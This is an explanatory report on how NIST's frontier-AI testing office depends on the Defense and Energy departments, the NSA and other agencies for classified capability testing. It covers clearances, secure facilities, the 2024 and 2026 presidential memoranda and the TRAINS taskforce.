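# How NIST borrows classified testing capacity for AI from other US agencies

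## What national-security testing of AI requires and what NIST lacks

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US government's measurement agency and part of the Department of Commerce. It maintains the country's physical standards and publishes cybersecurity guidance that much of industry follows, but it has no regulatory power. It also houses the main federal office for testing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Among other things, the office tries to find out whether these models could help someone break into a protected network or make a chemical or biological weapon.

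Some of these tests require only public knowledge, but others require classified information to write the questions or mark the answers. A presidential memorandum of October 2024 assigned the unclassified tests to NIST and the classified ones to the security agencies. The NIST office therefore seeks classified threat information, weapons expertise and secure facilities from the Departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health.

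### One office under three names

The office began as the US AI Safety Institute (AISI). According to NIST's website, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) slides from that month described the center as industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI and kept it within NIST. By fall 2026, the office was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its web pages used "SI" instead of "AI" almost everywhere.

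The division of labor stayed the same after the office was renamed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* includes among the office's current tasks leading the unclassified evaluations that bear on national security. These evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. The list also includes working with Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies on both the methods and the tests.

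The office is small, and its leadership has been unsettled. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, according to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. Four months later, an Associated Press story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), described a "tiny" division that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its officials formally report to the director of NIST, but the version in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that they had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

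### What a test takes

Testing for a dangerous capability starts with a threat model, which describes who might misuse the AI model, for what purpose, and at which step they would otherwise get stuck. An AI model gives an attacker little help by repeating chemistry found in a textbook, but a great deal by solving the step at which real attempts have failed. That step may be identified only in intelligence reports or in the files of old weapons programs.

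The testers then turn the threat model into questions or tasks and write down what a correct answer would contain. Some of this material comes from inside the office. NIST's job notice for an evaluator of biological AI models lists duties that include selecting benchmarks (fixed sets of questions for comparing models) and "ground-truth datasets" (collections of known right answers). Companies also supply material. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that the data company Scale published in October 2026 to help agencies judge the risk from AI models.

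Software can often score a hacking test, since the model either gets into the target computer or fails to. A free-text answer about a chemical process is harder to score because an expert has to read it against a rubric, decide whether the procedure would work, and estimate how much it would help someone who did not already know how to carry out the process.

Testers also need a version of the model that will answer dangerous questions. The public version of a chatbot refuses many of them, and a refusal helps testers assess the safeguards but not the model's underlying ability. For this reason, developers frequently give the office models with reduced safeguards or none, according to NIST's May 5, 2026 release, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By that date, the office had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

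The computers used for testing must be secure enough for the most sensitive thing on them, whether that is the question set, the model or the transcript of its answers. A hacking test also needs a mock network for the model to attack.

Finally, a finding is of little use unless someone can act on it, and NIST cannot block the release of a model. Its agreements with developers are voluntary, so it responds to a worrying result by talking to the company or briefing officials who have powers NIST lacks. When the result is classified, talking to the company is difficult because its engineers need permission to hear what went wrong.

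### Where secrecy enters

To illustrate the problem, suppose a soft-drink maker keeps its syrup recipe in a safe and wants to know whether a chatbot could help a rival copy it. A tester asks the chatbot how long the syrup must rest before bottling, and the chatbot answers that it needs nine hours in the cold.

A competent food chemist who has never seen the secret recipe can only say that the chatbot's answer of nine hours is plausible. If the recipe says nine hours, the chatbot has revealed a valuable secret, but if it says forty minutes, following the chatbot's advice would spoil the batch. The chemist cannot tell which is true, and neither could ten more chemists who have not seen the recipe. They may raise an alarm over a confident but wrong answer, or fail to flag a correct one because it contradicts published literature that is wrong.

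The company must protect more than the answer sheet. The rival could learn from the question alone that resting time matters. If the company published the score along with the chatbot's replies, the rival could work out which reply was right. In a weapons test, the questions, answers, transcripts and score may likewise all be secret.

Testers without access to classified information can partly work around this by testing a model on a similar task whose details are public, and treating skill there as a sign of skill at the classified task. Unclassified tests of dangerous capabilities mostly work this way. They can rule out some capabilities, since a model that fails the easier public task is unlikely to manage the classified one. But someone with access to the classified information still has to judge how closely the two tasks resemble each other.

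### Classification, clearances and secure rooms

The US government classifies most of its secrets by how much their disclosure could harm national security. Under the governing executive order, disclosure could cause damage at the Confidential level, serious damage at the Secret level, and exceptionally grave damage at the Top Secret level. A security clearance is a formal decision, made after a background investigation, that a person may see information up to a given level.

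To see classified information, a person needs both a clearance and a need-to-know, meaning that their duties require that particular information. Whoever holds the information decides whether the person needs it. Much intelligence is further restricted as sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which agencies divide into compartments that each require separate admission. In a job notice, "TS/SCI" means a Top Secret clearance plus eligibility for such compartments.

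Nuclear weapons data falls under a separate law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The act defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. Such data is classified from the moment it exists, without any official having to classify it. The Department of Energy issues its own clearances for it, called Q and L. A Top Secret clearance from another civilian department does not by itself give access, so a NIST chemist with full access to intelligence on foreign weapons could still be barred from seeing data on warhead design.

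Classified work also requires a secure room. The Security Industry Association (2026), a trade body, describes the most common type, the Defense Department's open storage area, as having reinforced walls, heavy doors, complex locks and alarms. Special access program facilities and sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs) are stricter. People may store, discuss or process compartmented intelligence only in a SCIF. Each SCIF needs accreditation, which *SCIF Definitions*, a glossary from the vendor SCIF Solutions, defines as formal approval that a specific place meets physical, technical and personnel standards. The computers inside need separate approval and usually have no connection to the internet.

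### Why the model is hard to bring inside

That last condition is a particular problem for AI testing. Outside testers rarely handle a frontier model directly. They send questions over the internet to the developer's servers and receive answers the same way. They can't do this with a secret question, because typing it would send it to machines and people without clearance. The model has to run instead on computers cleared to hold the question.

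The developer would have to move the model's weights into the government's room. The weights are the very large set of numbers that training produces and that, together with some software, make up the model. Anyone who copies them has the product, so a developer that has spent heavily on training must rely on the room's security, and on everyone with access to it, to protect its most valuable asset.

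Classified testing also faces practical obstacles. A frontier model runs on racks of specialized processors that need a lot of power and cooling, and most secure rooms have space only for desks and safes. The software that runs the model changes often, and when it fails, the engineers who can repair it may lack the clearance to enter. Storage devices that have been connected to a classified system usually stay with it, as do the logs a developer would want for finding a fault. By the time security officers have approved the machines, the company may have a newer model. Some cloud companies run data centers accredited for classified work, which solves much of the hardware problem but not the problems of trust, staff and timing.

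CAISI has looked for a way to test AI models without moving either the model or the benchmark. ExecutiveGov reported that CAISI set out with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, to develop testing methods for cases where one or the other "cannot be shared" because of intellectual property, data protection or national security. This is a research aim, so it isn't evidence that anyone has yet run a classified test of a frontier model this way.

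### What NIST has of its own

The usual premise is that NIST lacks clearances, secure facilities and weapons expertise. About clearances this is too strong.

The clearest evidence is NIST's job notice for a *Senior Cyber Offense Specialist*, open from February 3 to February 17, 2026. The specialist would connect the office's tests of hacking ability to the methods of real adversaries. Because the duties required "immediate access to classified intelligence," NIST would consider only people who already held a TS/SCI clearance. NIST set the same condition in a May 2026 notice, *Biologist, Lead for Large Language Model Chemical-Biological Security Evaluations*. The biologist would design and run evaluations of language models, and relevant experience included writing questions and rubrics and judging the models' outputs. An office that advertises such posts must have somewhere for the new employee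 to read the intelligence, although that place could belong to another agency.

Requiring a current clearance avoids a long wait but greatly shrinks the pool of candidates. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security, had roughly 250 prospective hires waiting for clearances in September 2026. Few people have expert offensive hacking experience, an understanding of AI models and a current TS/SCI clearance, and NIST hired for the post under a special authority for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates.

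Other posts in the same office did not require a clearance. The notice for the evaluator of biological AI models lists formalities such as citizenship, along with a financial disclosure and a drug test, but no clearance. A notice for AI evaluation and research on USAJOBS, the federal hiring site, doesn't list one either. So the office seems to want a few cleared people in particular roles, with most of the staff doing unclassified work.

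The office's demand for classified material may have grown since its early days, but comparison with an earlier job posting does not prove it. In October 2024 AISI advertised for a biologist to lead technical and policy work on its biosecurity team. NIST's *Biologist Job in Anywhere in the U.S. (remote job)* (2024) lists no clearance requirement and allows the biologist to work from home, where compartmented intelligence cannot be read. But the job was mainly about specialized models that predict or design biological sequences and structures, and its nearest later counterpart, the evaluator of biological AI models, needed no clearance either.

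Cleared posts also exist elsewhere in NIST. The manager of its research security program protects the agency's science from theft and foreign interference, and must be able to obtain a TS/SCI clearance, according to NIST's notice. NIST also asks an analyst in the same field to obtain and keep a Top Secret clearance. Neither job involves testing AI, but both show that the agency is used to putting its own people through the clearance process.

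These are all advertisements, which don't show that anyone took the jobs. By September 30, 2026, none of the office's six teams was hiring, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. NIST may have filled the cleared posts or frozen them. The office's public documents don't establish how many cleared people it employs.

NIST's budget documents give limited evidence of what it lacks. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, NIST asked for 34 more posts for CAISI, as part of a plan to raise the office's funding from $11 million to $27 million. Two of the posts are for senior cyber offense specialists. The pages that justify the increase don't mention clearances or secure rooms, and the list of posts includes no security officer and nobody with a weapons title. Job titles are a poor guide, though, since NIST advertised the post for an evaluator of biological models under the federal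 job series for information technology. An agency can also pay for a secure room out of its building funds, or use one that belongs to its parent department.

Official statements do not make clear whether CAISI has its own facilities for classified testing. It has offices in Washington and downtown San Francisco, and its careers page does not mention an accredited room in either. In its May 2026 release on new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, NIST wrote that the agreements "support testing in classified environments," but it did not specify whose environments or whether any such test had taken place. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the models "will be tested" in such environments, but NIST's wording supports only the weaker reading that the agreements allow it.

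*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo, proposes a much larger "CAISI+" and lists dedicated high-security computing facilities first among the requirements. This suggests that CAISI did not have such facilities on the necessary scale, although the memo argues for expansion and does not inventory what NIST owns.

The office has a cyber team and a chemical and biological team, and it has tried to recruit people for both who know the classified side of those fields. It has no nuclear team, and its stated focus is on risks from cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The lack of a nuclear team is unsurprising given who controls Restricted Data. NIST runs a research reactor and employs many physicists, but neutron science is a different field from weapons design. The rest of the agency has also had fewer staff to lend.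 NIST shed more than 700 positions after the start of 2025, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026).

Other agencies share NIST's shortage. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found that technical expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies, which lack expertise in national security. Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) counts CAISI and the Department of Energy's national laboratories among the government's pockets of AI talent, and describes such teams as typically small and overextended. An agency that agrees to help NIST may therefore have nobody free to do the work.

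### The legal means of borrowing

Congress gives each federal agency funds for its own purposes, so an agency that pays for another's work without legal authority breaks the rules on appropriations. Several lawful arrangements let agencies use one another's people and money, and they differ in how firmly they bind the lending agency.

The loosest arrangement is a memorandum of understanding, a signed document in which two agencies set out who will do what, what information they will exchange and whom to call. By itself it usually transfers no money, and neither side can take the other to court over it. It is quick to write and easy to announce. It is weak evidence that a partner has done any testing, since an agency can sign one and then assign nobody to the work.

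The Economy Act of 1932 allows the head of one agency to buy goods or services from another when the money is available, the order is in the government's best interest, the other agency can do the work or obtain it by contract, and a private company could not do it as conveniently or cheaply. The buyer pays the actual cost. Because an order specifies a task and a price, it is easier to trace than a memorandum. In the 2027 budget request, $579,000 of the $16 million increase for CAISI falls under goods and services from federal sources, the category for purchases from other agencies. The request does not identify the sellers or the purpose, and work that a partner pays for out of its own budget would not appear there.

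An agency can also borrow an employee through a detail, in which the person works for the borrowing agency for a time but stays on the home agency's payroll. The borrower normally reimburses the salary. In 1985 the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, ruled that lending an employee for free is proper mainly when the work also serves the lender's own mission or costs the lender next to nothing. Lending NIST an NSA analyst for free to help test models for hacking ability would plausibly qualify, because the NSA has its own reasons to want the results.

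Many of the most useful experts, however, are not federal employees. Contractors run most of the Energy Department's national laboratories, and outside institutions run the Defense Department's federally funded research and development centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes such centers as independent assessors of AI evaluations because they already have the secure facilities and technical staff. To borrow one of their scientists, NIST would use the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which permits temporary assignments from universities, state governments and these research centers, and lets the two sides agree on who pays.

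None of these arrangements transfers authority over classified information. The agency that classified a fact still decides who needs to know it, and the Department of Energy separately controls access to Restricted Data. NIST can help design a classified test, pay for it and lend staff to it, but it receives only the results its partner agrees to share.

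## The October 2024 memorandum: unclassified tests for NIST, classified tests for others

On October 24, 2024, President Biden (2024) issued the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, also known as National Security Memorandum 25. In it, he assigned unclassified tests of frontier models to NIST's AI Safety Institute (AISI) and directed other federal agencies to build the classified ones. Executive Order 14110, Biden's broad 2023 order on AI, had required the memorandum.

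Testing is only one of the memorandum's subjects. Shaw (2025), in *The National Security Memo on AI*, counts more than 80 assignments to agencies, many on topics such as the military's use of AI, visas for AI experts, and protecting AI companies from foreign spies. The rules on testing are in section 3.3. The memorandum also has a classified annex, so the public text may not list everything the agencies were told to do.

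A memorandum of this kind is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It puts no duties on companies and gives outsiders no right to sue, and a later president can withdraw it without asking Congress. A senior Biden administration official called the October 2024 memorandum a "formal charter" for AISI, according to *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

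### NIST's share

Biden's memorandum made AISI the government's primary point of contact with AI developers for voluntary testing, before and after a model's release. AISI was also to build a lasting ability to lead voluntary unclassified tests before release, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and AI systems' ability to act on their own. The memorandum also included privacy, discrimination and free expression as subjects for unclassified testing where appropriate.

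For cyber, chemical and biological risks, NIST leads the unclassified tests and other agencies build "complementary" classified ones. Biden excluded nuclear risk from NIST's list and gave it to the Department of Energy, which leads even the tests that use only public knowledge. He gave no reason, but the law on Restricted Data probably explains the choice, since testers without access to weapons data could not tell when an answer was secret.

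NIST's first concrete task was to "pursue" tests of at least two frontier models before their release, within 180 days and subject to the companies' cooperation. The tests were to measure whether a model could

- help with offensive cyber operations,
- speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons,
- carry out malicious acts on its own, or
- automate the creation of other models with such abilities.

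AISI was then to tell the developer, the White House and other agencies what it had found, and suggest remedies, before the developer released the model.

This target was modest because AISI could meet it with the partners it already had and without publishing anything. AISI had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. These gave it access to the companies' major new models before and after release, as described in the law firm Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements left out other frontier developers and did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

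NIST also had to write guidance for developers on topics including how to measure a model's usefulness for weapons or hacking, how to prevent misuse, and how to check that safeguards work. Separately, it had to develop or recommend benchmarks for general abilities such as science, mathematics and writing code.

If any agency determined that a model's abilities could significantly harm public safety, AISI was to be the main channel for telling the developer and recommending a remedy. That would include findings from classified NSA tests. Because AISI had little access to classified information, NIST might have to explain a problem to a company without knowing the details itself.

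NIST did not gain authority over all federal testing. Agencies remained free to test models they were considering buying, and Biden specifically excluded NIST from judging whether a model was fit for the government's own national-security work. The NSA could therefore test the same model both as a possible tool and as a possible danger, but NIST had a coordinating role only in the tests for danger.

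### The classified share

The memorandum directed the NSA, through its AI Security Center and in coordination with AISI, to develop the capability for "rapid systematic classified testing" of how far a model could speed up offensive cyber operations if misused. This makes the NSA responsible for the capability, although CSIS summarizes it as an instruction to AISI to collaborate with the NSA. The difference matters because the agency that builds a classified test normally also controls the questions and the results.

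The instructions to Energy were much more detailed. Working mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, it was to seek to develop tests for nuclear and radiological risks. Radiological risks include the spread of radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Energy's task included

- computers that could run both classified and unclassified tests, including tests that use Restricted Data and secret threat information,
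- automated tests that staff would update regularly,
- an interface through which people could red-team a model, that is, deliberately try to draw harmful output from it, and
- technical and legal arrangements for moving models quickly and securely into the department's facilities.

The last item was meant to help get a company's model weights into a classified facility. Biden also required the Department of Energy to finish its initial evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days after NNSA received the model at the right classification level. The department was to test the model largely as delivered and, where appropriate, after further training or other changes that might bring out more ability.

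The chemical and biological part was less definite and did not require any agency to have a working classified test by a given date. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Summary of Biosecurity Provisions in the October 2024 National Security Memorandum* (2024) lists the three steps for biological threats, which in the memorandum also cover chemical threats. Energy, Homeland Security and AISI would first write a roadmap for future classified evaluations, in consultation with the Defense Department. Homeland Security would provide ongoing expertise and threat information, and help other agencies interpret results. Energy would start a pilot project with staff and facilities able to run classified tests.

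The caution was partly because another government could mistake such tests for weapons research. To find out whether a model can help make a biological weapon, testers have to work through how someone would make one. The roadmap therefore had to include safeguards against that misunderstanding. The Department of Health and Human Services, the parent of the National Institutes of Health, had no named part in the classified tests, but it had a role in related work, such as better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

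A day later, the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) described the department as leading nuclear and radiological tests for the whole government, coordinating with other agencies on chemical and biological threats, and providing expertise and facilities. It did not mention NIST. The announcement is slight evidence of how Energy saw the partnership, because press releases usually put the issuing agency first, but it is consistent with the memorandum, which made Energy a lead agency rather than a supplier to NIST.

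### The deadlines

| Agency | Task | Days | Due date |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA, in coordination with AISI | Capability for classified tests of offensive cyber abilities | 120 | February 21, 2025 |
| Energy (NNSA), in coordination with AISI and the NSA | Capability for nuclear and radiological tests | 120 | February 21, 2025 |
| AISI | Voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before release | 180 | April 22, 2025 |
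| AISI | Guidance for developers on testing and managing risks | 180 | April 22, 2025 |
| AISI | Benchmarks or other methods for measuring general abilities | 180 | April 22, 2025 |
| Energy | First nuclear and radiological evaluation of a frontier model | 180 | April 22, 2025 |
| Energy, Homeland Security and AISI | Roadmap for classified chemical and biological evaluations | 210 | May 22, 2025 |
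| Energy | Pilot project for classified chemical and biological tests | 270 | July 21, 2025 |
| AISI | First annual report to the president on its findings and methods | 270 | July 21, 2025 |
| Energy | First annual report to the president on nuclear and radiological evaluations | 270 | July 21, 2025 |
| Homeland Security | Expertise and threat information for chemical and biological tests | none | Continuing |
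| All agencies that conduct or fund safety tests of AI | Results to AISI | 30 after each test | Continuing |

Every dated task in the table fell due after Donald Trump took office on January 20, 2025. The NSA and NNSA deadlines came first, 32 days into the new administration. The day after the signing, McKenzie (2024) noted in *Biden Sets Priorities for Applications of AI to National Security* that most of the memorandum's deadlines would arrive after Biden had left office, leaving much of the work to the next administration's discretion.

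The schedule was also tight. The Energy Department had 60 days between the due dates for the roadmap on chemical and biological tests and the pilot project. It also had 60 days to go from a new nuclear testing capability to a finished evaluation, which it could do only if a developer supplied a model.

Biden also required the heads of several departments, including Defense, Commerce and Energy, to report to the president on everything they had done under the memorandum, first within 270 days and then every year for at least five years. Homeland Security was not on the list, despite its continuing role in chemical and biological testing. The NSA was to report through the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence. Biden did not require any agency to publish its reports, so the lack of public reports is poor evidence about whether an agency did its work.

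### The 30-day sharing rule

Biden tried to keep NIST informed despite the divided system, using a rule that appeared strong. It required every agency that conducted or paid for AI safety testing to share the results with AISI within 30 days of completing a test.

The last words of the sentence limit the sharing to what is "consistent with applicable protections for classified and controlled information." Controlled information is unclassified material that law or policy still restricts, such as certain technical data. All the ordinary secrecy rules therefore still apply, including clearances, need-to-know, and the Department of Energy's separate control of Restricted Data.

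Suppose the NSA gives a model ten classified hacking tasks and the model completes seven. The NSA could argue that any of three responses followed the rule. It could show a cleared NIST employee the full transcripts in a secure room. It could tell NIST, in one unclassified sentence, that the model is good enough at hacking to cause concern. Or it could decide that even the score would reveal which of the NSA's methods an AI model can reproduce, and send nothing until it found a safe way to describe the result.

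If the agency shared the transcripts, NIST could compare the classified test with its own public ones to see how good the public ones were, but it could not show the transcripts to engineers without clearances. If the agency shared only the single sentence, NIST could warn the company but could not explain what to fix. Section 3.3 does not require an unclassified summary or name anyone to settle a dispute between NIST and an agency that withholds a result.

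Even when secrecy is not a problem, test results may arrive too late. AISI was supposed to give developers feedback before release, but the 30-day limit for sharing results starts only when the other agency completes its test. The Department of Energy could take 30 days to evaluate a model and another 30 to share the result with NIST without breaking the rules. The developer, which has no obligation to delay its product, might have released it by then.

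The rule's scope is also unclear. It applied to "safety testing and evaluations," and an agency that tested a model before buying it could say it had examined the model's performance, not its safety. Yet those tests may produce the information NIST wants, because they show what a model can do with secret material on a secret network.

### No new money

The memorandum specifies no funding for any of this work. Biden made it subject to the availability of appropriations, a standard condition that agencies may spend only what Congress has given them. CSIS notes that without new budget legislation, the executive branch could do little to increase funding for the memorandum's data center and power supply plans. The same limit applied to testing.

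Each agency therefore had to pay for its tests from its existing budget or ask Congress for more. NNSA, whose main job is maintaining nuclear weapons, had to find processors, secure space and scientists internally. NIST gained no funds to order work from its partners under the Economy Act, so it had to rely on their willingness to carry out the president's instructions at their own expense. The NSA's budget is classified, so the public cannot trace what it spent on testing.

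### The memorandum's status in 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on the first day of the new administration but did not revoke National Security Memorandum 25, which the order had called for. The Federal Register's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists 78 revoked actions, and the memorandum is not among them. Biden had issued it as a separate directive, so it did not lapse with the order. The memorandum took its definitions from the order, including that of a "dual-use foundation model," roughly a large general-purpose model that someone could put to seriously dangerous uses. Agencies could still look up the definition in the revoked text.

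Two reviews put the memorandum in doubt. In the same order, Trump told the national security adviser to review every national security memorandum of the Biden years and recommend by March 6, 2025 which to rescind. Three days later he signed a second order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which required White House officials to review all actions taken under Executive Order 14110 and identify any that might hold back American dominance in AI.

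The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* concluded that the second review would include the memorandum, because the revoked order had required one. Trump's order only told officials to begin that review immediately. The Council expected it to last 180 days, but that period applied to a separate AI action plan. Trump did not require either group of reviewers to publish its conclusions.

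The memorandum was still in effect after the March date, according to *Assessing Throughlines in the Trump Administration's AI Regulatory Approach* (2025), an April 2 analysis by the law firm WilmerHale. By then the NSA and NNSA deadlines had passed, and the 180-day tasks were due in less than three weeks. WilmerHale also reported that some AI companies had asked the administration to keep AISI so that it could continue testing.

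Shaw had thought in January that the testing provisions might survive because they imposed no requirements on companies. Shaw also pointed out that Trump could informally tell agencies to stop or change their work before issuing any formal document. The memorandum remained legally in force, so agencies still had their instructions, but this does not show that they followed them.

### Presidential Memorandum 11

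Trump ended the arrangement on June 5, 2026, with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" Biden's memorandum and its associated guidance in Section 3(f). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) said the old memorandum had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and had left the military dependent on single vendors. Neither complaint was about testing how useful models are to attackers.

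All the dated tasks in the table fell due while Biden's memorandum was in force, the last of them more than ten months before Trump rescinded it, so the rescission does not excuse any missed deadline. It cancelled the continuing requirements: the 30-day sharing rule, Homeland Security's duty to supply expertise, and the annual reports, whose second round would have been due by July 2026.

Presidential Memorandum 11 legally replaces the October 2024 memorandum, but it does not provide a replacement for each task in section 3.3. Trump did not address it to the Secretary of Commerce, and the public text never mentions NIST. It has no point of contact for AI developers, no orders to test models for nuclear, chemical or biological risks, and no requirement to share results with a civilian office. It mainly covers how military and intelligence agencies can acquire AI quickly and rely on it.

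The new memorandum assigns its testing work to the security agencies. The NSA and the Director of National Intelligence were to submit standard methods for national-security testing to the White House within 120 days, by October 3, 2026. Defense, Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's AI Security Center were to form partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI from theft and attack, which could include joint red-teaming. The agencies were to coordinate their dealings with companies "when practicable." A plan for new computing facilities was to include a test range for national-security uses of AI.

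Mike Horowitz, who helped write the Biden-era policies, saw more continuity than change behind the rhetoric, and Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, did not consider the new memorandum a dramatic break. Both spoke to Breaking Defense for its article *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*. They were discussing how the military uses AI, including the testing of systems it adopts, and the two memoranda do have much in common on that subject. But only the earlier one sets out a division of labor with NIST.

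NIST did not need Biden's memorandum to test models. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI predated it, and Presidential Memorandum 11 leaves intact the powers that agencies have by law. Three days before signing that memorandum, Trump had also named NIST in Executive Order 14409 as one of the agencies to consult on the release of frontier models. NIST could therefore continue its unclassified work and its partners could continue to help, but NIST could no longer cite the instruction in Biden's memorandum that they do so. A classified annex to the new memorandum was due by September 3, 2026, and any instruction in it to help NIST would be secret.

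## The TRAINS taskforce from 2024 to 2026

On November 20, 2024, four weeks after Biden's memorandum, NIST announced a joint testing group called the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. None of the memorandum's dated tasks was to create such a group, but NIST presented it as a way to carry out the "whole-of-government approach" that the memorandum called for. The taskforce covers all of NIST's main partners, which no single memorandum of understanding or staff loan does.

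### Members and promises

NIST's own office, then called AISI, chairs the taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members:

- Defense, with the NSA and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which helps the military adopt AI
- Energy, with ten national laboratories
- Homeland Security, with its cyber agency, CISA
- the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency

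The Department of Energy's copy of the announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024), lists the ten laboratories: Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Sandia and Savannah River. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia are the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, but Lawrence Berkeley does no classified research, so a laboratory's membership does not mean that it would contribute classified knowledge.

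The taskforce's subjects go well beyond NIST's share of the testing under the memorandum. As well as chemical, biological and cyber risks, they include nuclear and radiological security, critical infrastructure such as power and water systems, and conventional military capabilities. As chair, NIST could therefore call meetings on subjects where it had no authority to lead tests. NIH also gained a formal place on the taskforce, although the memorandum had given its parent department no named role in classified testing.

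NIST wrote that each member would "lend its unique subject matter expertise, technical infrastructure, and resources." The members would jointly develop new evaluation methods and benchmarks, assess national-security risks, and hold red-teaming exercises. Taken literally, this would meet most of NIST's needs. An NSA analyst's knowledge of how real intrusions work counts as expertise, and a laboratory's secure computers count as infrastructure. "Resources" could mean money, staff, or very little.

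The timing was poor because Trump was to take office in two months and had said he would repeal the Biden order under which AISI began. Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* reported both the new taskforce and doubt about the institute's future.

### What NIST did not announce

The announcement contains no budget, staff numbers or schedule. NIST cited no law under which members would lend anything and did not say that members had to contribute.

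The most important of these gaps is probably that joining the taskforce gave members no new duties. The chair cannot order the NSA to send an analyst, for example. Some members already had instructions, but those came from President Biden's memorandum, not the taskforce, and ended in June 2026. According to Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, no law requires anyone in the federal government to listen to the NIST office or gives it the job of coordinating other agencies on AI risk.

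NIST could not easily pay for help either. Transformer puts the office's 2026 funding at about $15 million, which includes $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. That money has to cover all the office's work, including unclassified tests and research on standards.

NIST also did not specify who would control the results of a joint exercise. Under the normal secrecy rules, it could chair an exercise at Los Alamos and receive only a one-line summary of the results.

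Only one member, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, appears to have published its own account of joining. Its article from December 27, 2024, named its two representatives (PNNL, 2024). Jessica Baweja, an applied research psychologist, led a group on AI literacy at the laboratory's AI center, and Nathan Hodas led its investment in generative AI. Baweja expected the taskforce to let AI safety experts evaluate models before deployment, and Hodas hoped to learn which safeguards new models might need.

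The article shows that at least one laboratory assigned two people to the taskforce. Both had backgrounds in AI, and PNNL did not describe either as a weapons expert. The article was written five weeks after the taskforce was founded, so it contains plans but no results.

### A new name for the chair

The taskforce survived the change of administration. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned AISI into CAISI in June 2025, the new center continued to chair it. CAISI also remained limited to unclassified testing, so it still needed partners for classified work. The House Science Committee (2026), in a background paper for a January hearing, lists unclassified work among the tasks that Lutnick gave the center.

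The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, supported this arrangement. It recommended that CAISI lead evaluations of frontier models for national-security risks, working with developers and with agencies that know about cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It also recommended that CAISI, the security agencies and research institutions jointly build and update these evaluations, and that CAISI look for security flaws and foreign influence in AI systems from rival countries. The plan set no deadlines for these recommendations, whereas Biden had given agencies specific tasks and dates.

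Under the plan, CAISI also had to study Chinese frontier models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points and publish the results "as appropriate," according to a letter to Lutnick from the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (Khanna (2026)). One such study, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* from December 2025, reported that a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7% in English. But CAISI could download that model and question it without any secret information, so the evaluation reveals little about the taskforce.

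It is unclear how much the taskforce has grown. March 2026 slides from NIST (2026) call CAISI a "central hub" for testing AI models across the government and list the current members of TRAINS as CAISI, Homeland Security with CISA, Energy, Defense, the NSA and NIH, all original members. But on May 4, NIST added a note to its 2024 announcement saying that the taskforce had "continued to expand" and now had participants from more than ten agencies.

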